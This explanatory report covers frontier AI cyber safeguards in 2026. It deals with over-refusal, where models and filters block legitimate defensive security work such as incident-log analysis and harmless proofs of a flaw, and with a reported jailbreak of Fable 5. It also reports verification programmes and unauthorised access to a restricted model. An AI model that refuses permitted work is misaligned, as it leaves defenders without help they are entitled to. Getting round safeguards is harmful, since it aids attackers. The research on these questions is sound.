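Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached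 only into the safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the added limits as a response to the government's concerns.

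The new classifier makes defenders' work harder because it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's comparison is right, defenders bear this burden to block something that eight other models would have done anyway. But the comparison comes from Anthropic, whose product was off the market, and a government might reasonably have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else the technique could unlock.

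The episode was hard to resolve partly because nobody had an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that developers and governments can discuss a safeguard failure in the same terms and decide how urgently to act. The scale has four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
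- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique would score low on capability gain, since weaker models could do the same things.

### From Fable 5.1 to GPT-6

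Fable 5.1, released on September 1, simplified the rule on finding vulnerabilities. Every user may now look for flaws in source code, but the classifiers still block looking for them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not.

This is a fair guide for a company's private code. It is less useful for open-source software such as the photo library, because an attacker can download the source as easily as a maintainer. It also shuts out defenders who want to examine a product they bought without its source. But a classifier can apply the rule by checking the files provided, without estimating how hard a flaw is to find.

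Anthropic widened the safety margin again for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, but Fable 5.1 still blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 blocked even fewer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. The blocks had been a major complaint among developers. Anthropic told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

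The decline continued with Fable 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about another 60% in early testing and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. If this reduction and the earlier one applied to the same user, about one in six of the original blocks would remain. That is only a rough guess, since the two figures measure different things and both come from Anthropic.

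The categories have changed less. Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for penetration testing and exploit generation, and Opus 4.8 still answers them instead. As the main model improves and the substitute stays the same, a security team loses more capability each time a request is blocked.

OpenAI's latest models raised the same problem. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working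 exploits, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards before release, and outside tests show how strict they are in practice.

### How often models refuse safe requests

In an early study, *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts that students had written while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US college competition. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points in a system's setup), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none about log analysis. These figures count vague answers as refusals, so they somewhat overstate how often students got no help at all.

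The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. When the researchers removed the statement and repeated the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

Those models are long out of date. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is a much more current test that covers ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 but not Fable. The researchers took 430 pieces of vulnerable software and asked each model for an analysis of the flaw, a proof of vulnerability and an exploit.

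Proofs can differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. The oversized photo caption shows only that the faulty code is reachable, while some proofs come close to a complete attack. Three security experts therefore rated each proof by how much work an attacker would still have to do. The ratings seem to reflect real differences in how much the proofs help. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced a working exploit in 26 of 27 cases when it started from one of the most dangerous proofs, and in 15 of 27 without one.

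In the main analysis, the researchers counted all 430 analyses and the 157 less dangerous proofs as safe requests, and the other 273 proofs and all 430 exploits as risky. A well-judged safeguard would answer the 587 safe requests and refuse the 703 risky ones.

None of the models came close to both refusing the risky requests and answering the safe ones. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused all 157 of the less dangerous proofs. GPT-6 Astra behaved almost exactly as if its rule were to allow analysis and refuse everything else. It refused only five analyses, and so answered 72.4% of the safe requests. Opus 5.5 answered 37.6%. Since it refused every proof, it must also have refused nearly half of the analyses.

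The two remaining closed models were more permissive, but not much better at telling dangerous proofs from harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the less dangerous proofs and 13% of the more dangerous ones. Opus 4.8 refused more of the less dangerous proofs (93.0%) than of the more dangerous ones (75.8%). When the classifier flags a cyber request to Fable, Opus 4.8 takes over, so someone who asks Fable for a harmless proof may well get a second refusal.

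Saebo and colleagues counted a switch to a weaker model as a refusal, so their results make Opus 5.5 look more restrictive than users would find it. The boundary between safe and risky is also partly a matter of opinion. When two experts rated the same proof, they put it on the same side 82% of the time, so a classifier can hardly be expected to draw the boundary more sharply than experts do.

The providers' filters and model switches, not the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. A company can therefore change what its users may do by adjusting the filter, without retraining the model. This probably helps explain how Fable's block rate could fall so quickly.

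When the model is an agent, it also matters how early it refuses. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (small pieces of text) before a filter stopped it. In 12 runs by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra that ended in a refusal, the agent had already left a working proof or exploit in its workspace. The newer GPT models stop much sooner, and GPT-6 Astra refused immediately in 863 of 865 cases. An immediate refusal leaves no exploit behind, and defenders don't lose a long run halfway through.

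The three open-weight models refused between zero and ten of the 1,290 requests, and they completed roughly 60% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

### When a block comes during an attack

Blocking defenders' requests harms them most when they have no time to look for another tool. In July 2026, after an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, its staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

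The company did not name the providers. The work would clearly have been benign under Anthropic's categories, which put log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering in the group that the classifiers should not block. But an investigator has to give the model large amounts of hostile material.

David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls this friction the "safety penalty". *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) uses the term for any case where safeguards meant to protect the public get in the way of legitimate security work. When a model refuses, an analyst has to do the job by hand. Bianco writes that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response, although the company's own account gives no figure for the delay. Bianco also points out that few organisations could have switched so easily, and advises security teams to track how often their models refuse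 and plan around the results.

Bianco also argues that attackers do not face this penalty. That is true of attackers who run open-weight models, but those who want the most capable models face the same filters as everyone else. The filters are meant to keep those models from attackers. Hugging Face took a similar view, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

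Some complaints concerned much simpler work. When Fable 5 came out, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, found that it would not read a blog post even loosely related to security. SC Media reported that Matt Suiche, another security researcher, set off the safeguards by asking for secure code. Both cases predate the autumn reductions, and Anthropic says its classifiers now trigger less often on secure coding, among other tasks.

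### Why asking for a reason does not help much

To test whether it helps to let users explain what they are doing, Saebo and colleagues added a sentence of context, such as a class assignment or a penetration test for a client, to 50 of their tasks. Three of the five models hardly reacted. Opus 5.5 became more cautious, and with the class assignment its rate of answering safe requests fell from 53.4% to 37.0%. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and its rate of refusing risky requests fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%. Anyone can type such a sentence, so a model that becomes more permissive in response is easier to misuse, while one that becomes more cautious helps fewer honest users.

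Researchers at the security firm Irregular propose ignoring the stated reason altogether. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, observed three leading models refuse one request and grant another that asked for identical actions, because the opening words differed. They suggest that companies judge the technical content of a request on five points:

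- how much of an attack the model would be carrying out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much the answer could improve a system's security
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

Requests to check a private codebase differ in how much they would help an attack. Looking for unused code contributes nothing, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing exploits for those flaws is the main technical work of an attack, and running the exploits against targets found online completes it. A company could still allow a somewhat risky request if it is very useful to defenders and very common. CyberDualEval suggests that current filters give too little weight to these benefits, since they refuse a crash demonstration as readily as an exploit.

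Linder and colleagues acknowledge that judging requests one at a time will miss an attack split into many small, harmless-looking requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, partly to detect such patterns and to find and reduce false positives. But a company investigating a break-in may not want its logs, and any passwords in them, stored on someone else's servers. Hugging Face counted keeping its data in-house as a second benefit of using its own model.

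Developers mainly use verified access to handle work that no classifier can clear from the text alone. Organisations can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use Mythos with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI launched its own specialised model in November, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes as a version of Astra built to keep vulnerability research in scope. Verification supplies the context that a request lacks, but only for organisations that have applied in advance. A company that has never applied and discovers an intruder on a Saturday night still needs the classifier to accept its logs.

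## Checking who the user is

In a trusted access programme, a model's developer checks who holds an account, as well as using a classifier to screen the account's requests. Suppose the photo website hires a testing firm to find out whether an intruder could get in through the caption flaw. If the developer has already checked the firm, it can relax the classifier for the firm's account and keep the usual restrictions for everyone else.

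OpenAI and Anthropic run similar programmes. Applicants prove who they are, describe their security work and, for riskier work, send evidence that they have done it before. The company then gives the account a tier, which unlocks some of the dual-use work that the classifiers normally block. The company still prohibits plainly malicious work, monitors the account and can revoke its access.

### OpenAI's two tiers

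OpenAI started its programme in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the programme as a way to reduce the friction that earlier restrictions caused for legitimate security work.

In April OpenAI added tiers and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for users who passed the strictest checks. It then released a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, which it later updated. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that the update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5. The difference is small, so vetted users probably gained more from fewer refusals than from any extra skill.

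OpenAI introduced its current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on August 10, The Stack reported. Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Red adds penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development, and only organisations can apply for it.

An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan and at least one physical security key, a small device that proves at sign-in that its owner is present. Software keys don't count, because someone could copy them. The applicant then goes through an identity check and must be at least 18. OpenAI gave existing users until October 1 to meet the same conditions. The stricter sign-in turns off passwords and ordinary account recovery, and OpenAI warns that people who lose all their keys may never get back into their accounts.

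Organisations follow a different process, described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The organisation fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-verification company, runs a "Know Your Business" check on the organisation. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. After approval, restrictions stay in place until an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular people or projects. People who use it through OpenAI's coding app must also turn it on there before making a request. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, so that staff log in through the organisation's own system. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, needs a separate approval and by default accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered.

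Some customers have an agreement that OpenAI will not retain their data. Daybreak approval does not include such an agreement, and a project that has one generally needs an extra system, Private Safety Processing, before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

The effect of each tier depends on the model, according to the rules OpenAI had in force at the end of November.

| Model | Unverified user | Blue | Red |
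|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

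A freelance researcher who has bought the key and passed the identity check still faces the same filters on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best model, as an unverified user. Verification helps individuals only with OpenAI's less capable models.

### From Project Glasswing to an application form

Anthropic began with a much shorter list of users when it launched Project Glasswing in April, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations by Axios's count and about 50 by Quartz's. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the purpose as giving the organisations behind the most critical software time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

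In early June, CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported that about 150 more organisations in 15 countries were joining the project. By then, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). But in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

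Meanwhile, Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program reduced blocking for vetted teams on its Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on October 6 that the program would now have three tiers, all including Mythos. Glasswing members moved into the highest tier and did not need a new review for current models.

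| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

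Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals applying for Defense Access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give a legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs one of several credentials, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A small firm with none of these can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can produce a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. In-house teams document their employer's security programme and their own skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

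Under these rules, a volunteer who maintains the photo library could get Defense Access, which would let them confirm the caption flaw but not write an exploit for it. The firm testing the website would need Red Team Access and then a second approval, because by default the programme covers only work on an organisation's own systems.

Approved users must still follow most of the usual rules. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, and the classifiers still block some permitted work by mistake. Anthropic requires data retention for monitoring, with exceptions for some organisations, and may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation in either of the upper tiers exceeds its user limit in the developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users is back within the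 limit.

OpenAI has described a more gradual response to abuse. Under an April plan that TechInformed summarised, the company could block more strictly, cut users' quotas, make them log in again, move them down a tier or remove them.

### How the two compare in December 2026

In April, Anthropic had admitted about 40 organisations, while OpenAI was planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*).

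Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions on individuals have since more or less reversed. An independent researcher can now apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 with reduced restrictions on defensive work, and should hear back in two days. OpenAI offers the same researcher no reduction on GPT-6.2 Astra. The two companies' rules for offensive work are now similar. Both accept only organisations, and both require further approval for access above the ordinary red-team tier.

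OpenAI's and Anthropic's criteria also overlap. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", the last of which gives it wide discretion. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives more specific grounds for refusal. Anthropic may turn down an organisation whose main business is not cyber defence, whose identity it cannot confirm, or whose government might force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the capabilities are more likely to be put to other uses.

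Scale is harder to compare because OpenAI's figure of thousands was a plan, while Anthropic's figure of 200 counted Glasswing partners before the October expansion. Neither company appears to have published how many people apply, how many it rejects or how many approved users it has caught misusing a model. The best available indication of demand is Anthropic's remark that so many organisations want Red Team Access that reviews are taking longer than the two-week target. Without a rejection rate or a count of abuse cases, outsiders can't tell whether the vetting stops dangerous applicants or mostly inconveniences safe ones.

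### The government's part

The US government has influenced these lists since the spring, at first through objections. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials opposed an attempt to expand Glasswing to about 120 organisations, citing security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the company answered that "compute is not a constraint" and said it was discussing new members with the government. About a month later, it announced an expansion twice as large.

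An executive order of June 2 gave officials a formal role, though developers' participation is voluntary. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Mondaq quotes the order's disclaimer that it creates no mandatory licensing.

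Ten days later the Commerce Department, acting under a different power, imposed the mandatory export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Its June 26 letter dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). For a few days, the government directly decided which defenders could use Anthropic's strongest cyber model.

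Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the same day OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 in return for Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department kept the right to bring the licences back if the company falls short or circumstances change, as Cyber Security News (2026) reported.

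The review for Specialized Access is still publicly visible, and in it Anthropic examines every applicant "in collaboration with the US government". It is unclear from that wording whether officials can veto an applicant. Government agencies are also customers. The NSA was testing Mythos Preview in April, and agencies that wanted GPT-5.4-Cyber went through the same vetting as companies, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*.

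### What the checks miss

A passport check confirms a person's name but not what they will do, so an employee with a grudge or a criminal with a clean record would pass. The past work that Anthropic requires is better evidence, because an accredited firm with real clients is hard to fake. But a good record doesn't prove that a particular job is lawful, and some groups that break into systems for hire could presumably produce impressive credentials too.

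Neither company checks the permission for each test. Anthropic accepts an in-house team's confirmation that it gets approval in advance, and OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within what they are authorised to do. But both companies know whose account ran a test, which should deter anyone with a business to lose from testing without permission.

Outsiders can also get in without applying, however carefully a company chooses its users. Anthropic had chosen about 40 organisations to use Mythos Preview, but a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day it was announced and kept using it regularly, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed two weeks later. One member of the group was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted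 Mythos AI model* adds that the group guessed the model's web address and got in through the contractor's environment. Anthropic found no evidence that they had affected its core systems.

A more serious case is unconfirmed. One person familiar with the June export controls told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5 (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, 2026).

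Both companies have since tightened account security. OpenAI has added physical keys, and Anthropic now limits API keys (the codes that let a program call the model) to seven days in Defense Access. From December 15, Anthropic will ban long-lived keys there and require a login method that a fake website can't capture. Red Team Access also calls for background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. These measures should work well against a thief with a stolen password but do less to stop an employee from running a friend's requests. For several of the measures, Anthropic relies on the applicant's word that they are in place.

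The checks can also go wrong by themselves. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the individual accounts it affected, which suggests that the process had approved some people without checking them properly. It apologised and told them to reapply under current rules, with no guarantee of approval. One user wrote in a forum post, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, that they had approved access for more than a month, lost it because of the fault, and then had their account found ineligible in a new check. This is a single complaint, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rules, which don't allow support staff to override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

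### When a partner does the checking

Many organisations will use these models through a security company they already employ. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, PwC, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare among the members of its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. The partner holds the access to the model, agrees the limits of each job with the customer and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

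Under this arrangement, the partner judges the purpose of the work, and it is the company best placed to do so. It has signed the contract with the photo website, knows which machines belong to the site and can telephone someone there. OpenAI can monitor the model's traffic but can't tell from it whether the customer owns the network. OpenAI vets only the partner, so it has to trust the partner's checks on the customer.

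TechInformed also says that, for the small hospitals and utilities OpenAI hopes to reach this way, the oversight risk moves to the intermediary. It cites a report from the security company Guardz in which 26% of detections involved misuse of remote management tools, the software that service providers use to look after customers' machines. Attackers already exploit the channel through which these customers would receive help, and a provider with a permissive model would be an even better target.

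Anthropic has been slower to open this route. It approves each outside service separately, and in those it has accepted so far, customers receive finished work but cannot direct the model. It does not yet take applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

### Who gets left out

Anthropic and OpenAI now make many of the decisions about who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that competitive advantage in security now comes from access to models as well as from talent, data and infrastructure. A security vendor without access could therefore lose customers to one that has it, even if both are equally good at the work. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview while the company had no formal programme for deciding who should get the model. Axios also notes that selective access lets both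 companies make money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

The companies' main reply is that the alternatives are worse. In June Anthropic wrote that it didn't have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. If that is right, someone has to decide who gets access, and OpenAI's approach is to include as many defenders as it can verify. The October application form meets part of the objection, since published criteria are fairer than lobbying. Appeals remain weak, because Anthropic makes rejected applicants wait seven days to try again, and OpenAI may give individual applicants another attempt but doesn't explain the rejection.

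Foreign defenders have less control over whether they get access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. By the summer it had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. In September it offered access to the government of Ukraine, whose incident response team handled nearly 6,000 cases in 2025. A hospital in a country with no such partnership may need the tools just as much. The hospital also can do nothing to remove Anthropic's reasonable concern that a government could force an organisation to hand over access.

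A foreign organisation can still lose access after it has been admitted. During the 18 days of export controls, it would have needed a licence to use Mythos 5, whatever its record. American customers also lost the model for most of that time, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry. SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* drew the lesson that a regulator can, at short notice, take away a model that a critical workflow depends on.

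Both companies have offered money to help small defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support. The subsidised access lasts six months. *Daybreak*, also from OpenAI, invites local governments, community banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers and others to register. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. Credits make the models cheaper, but a town water utility with one IT employee still has nobody to run an agent, judge its findings and install the fixes. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its April plan and proposed to reach such places through security vendors and industry bodies.

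## Delivering patches without access to the model

A developer can help customers repair their software without giving them direct access to the model that finds the flaws. It runs a strong model behind a fixed interface and gives the customer only a finding, a suggested patch or a security alert. Anthropic adopted this design for Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026 because it considers direct access the riskiest arrangement. A malicious user who can converse with the model can try to steer it towards an attack, and has much less opportunity to do so when they can only collect a patch.

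### One scan, from repository to patch

Claude Security, in public beta for companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, searches source code for vulnerabilities. If the photo website subscribes, an administrator turns the product on and connects the site's repositories, which hold its code and the history of every change. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, Claude first reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes how the software runs, who can reach it and which risks the company has accepted. Employees can correct this description and add documents to it. The first scan takes from several minutes to several hours.

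A Mythos model scans the code, following data from one file to another and checking each suspected flaw before reporting it. For the caption flaw, it would return a finding in the memory-safety category, with the lines of code involved, the evidence, a severity and advice on the fix. The severity depends on the website as well as the bug. The finding would be critical if any visitor could upload a photo and use the flaw to read and change data, but high if only customers with a login could upload photos.

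An employee who clicks "Fix" opens a Claude Code session that runs one of the models the company already uses. That model writes the patch, because Mythos is available only for the scan. A person must approve each patch before it is applied. Claude later checks whether the patch was applied and reopens the finding if the flaw returns.

The approval step needs someone who understands the code. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex vulnerabilities from real software. The models did not often produce a patch that closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place, as many did in DARPA's competition. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer who only checks that the tests pass would miss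 this kind of error.

### What the interface withholds

Customers can't ask Mythos for a working exploit, send it to attack a running website or use it for other work. Each Claude Security project has a chat window, but the chat runs on a model that the customer's organisation already allows. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their products in the same way. It says that both it and these partners check that the model stays within its task.

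A finding still contains much more than a patch. One field, "How the attack works", explains how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw, and another lists the conditions an attack would need. Developers use these details to decide what to fix first. Users of the interface therefore don't receive the exploit, but they do receive most of the diagnosis, which is the part of the work that attackers and defenders both do.

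Anthropic relies mainly on its terms to ensure that customers own the code they scan. Customers agree to scan only code that their company owns and has the right to scan. They may not scan outside projects, except open-source code that is part of their own codebase. The technical check covers only access to the code. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, an owner installs Anthropic's app and chooses which repositories it can read. For other hosts, the customer supplies the repository's address and an access token.

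These steps show that a customer can open a repository, but not who owns the code inside. A stricter check would be hard to build because most companies' repositories mix their own code with other people's. The photo website's operators can legitimately scan their copy of the image library. If the scan finds the caption flaw, they have a zero-day that affects every other site using the library.

Some defenders can't use the hosted product because it doesn't support zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic keeps none of a customer's data. Companies that require it can run a plugin on their own account, but the plugin uses whatever models that account has, which may not include Mythos.

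### OpenAI's and Google's designs

Codex Security restricts developers' interaction with the model less. It runs inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where developers can scan a codebase, trace possible attack paths, test whether a finding is real and generate a patch. Developers interact with the model throughout, so the limits come from the classifiers and the user's Daybreak tier. OpenAI's partner products are closer to Claude Security because the partner keeps direct access to the model.

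OpenAI also uses its models on its own systems, in what it calls Defense Factory. *The defender's window is closing* describes a continuous loop in which agents list the company's systems, look for flaws, reproduce them in isolated environments, find the team responsible and prepare a fix. It began as an emergency effort in which more than 250 people closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI says other companies can copy the design using their own approved access.

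Google's CodeMender, in preview since July, goes further than Claude Security in proving its findings. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), the agent writes an exploit and runs it in an isolated environment that the customer manages. A working exploit proves that the flaw matters, but the safety of running it depends on the isolation. If the exploit works, CodeMender writes a patch, a model judges whether the patch disrupts the application, and a developer decides whether to accept it.

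CodeMender can also scan open-source and third-party software, which Anthropic's terms mostly rule out. Google limits the risk by giving ordinary customers its generally available models and reserving the CodeMender version that uses Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for a small set of governments and trusted partners.

Big Sleep, an older Google agent, specialises in finding flaws. Big Sleep and CodeMender examine all code changes in Chrome, Google's browser, every 24 hours. They blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

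### Keeping findings secret until there is a fix

A list of unfixed flaws, with locations and explanations, would be very useful to an attacker. Claude Security lets a company restrict who can view a project. But it can also send new findings to chat and ticketing tools such as Slack and Jira, and the company must then protect those copies too.

Flaws in shared software are harder to keep secret because the finder and the people who can fix them belong to different organisations. The two sides usually follow coordinated disclosure, as DARPA's organisers did, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and withholds the details until a fix is out or a deadline has passed. When Anthropic scans open-source projects itself, it passes many of the results to six outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw, rate it and write the report for the maintainers.

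Anthropic (2026) publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding so that it can later prove what it found. The hash is a short code computed from the finding's text. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the details are published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. The ledger of hashes had 7,349 entries by November 2.

This kind of secrecy failed in October 2026 for PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. The details leaked a day before the planned disclosure, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). The PHP team released emergency fixes on October 21.

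Many operators took their websites offline that day. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that this was a precaution and doesn't show that anyone had hacked the sites. Others spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited frontier AI with finding the flaws before attackers did. But Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on October 17, four days before the patches and well before the leak. Someone had either found the flaws independently or heard about them early. The researchers may still have found the flaws first, but at least one attacker was trying to exploit them before most defenders could fix them.

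*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attack activity grew quickly once the patches were public and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

### From a patch to an exploit

Even when disclosure goes to plan, a patch shows where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, find the lines that changed and work out what they were meant to prevent. In the photo library, the new length check would point to the caption routine. A publicly known flaw, which security researchers call an n-day, stays useful to attackers for as long as people run the old version.

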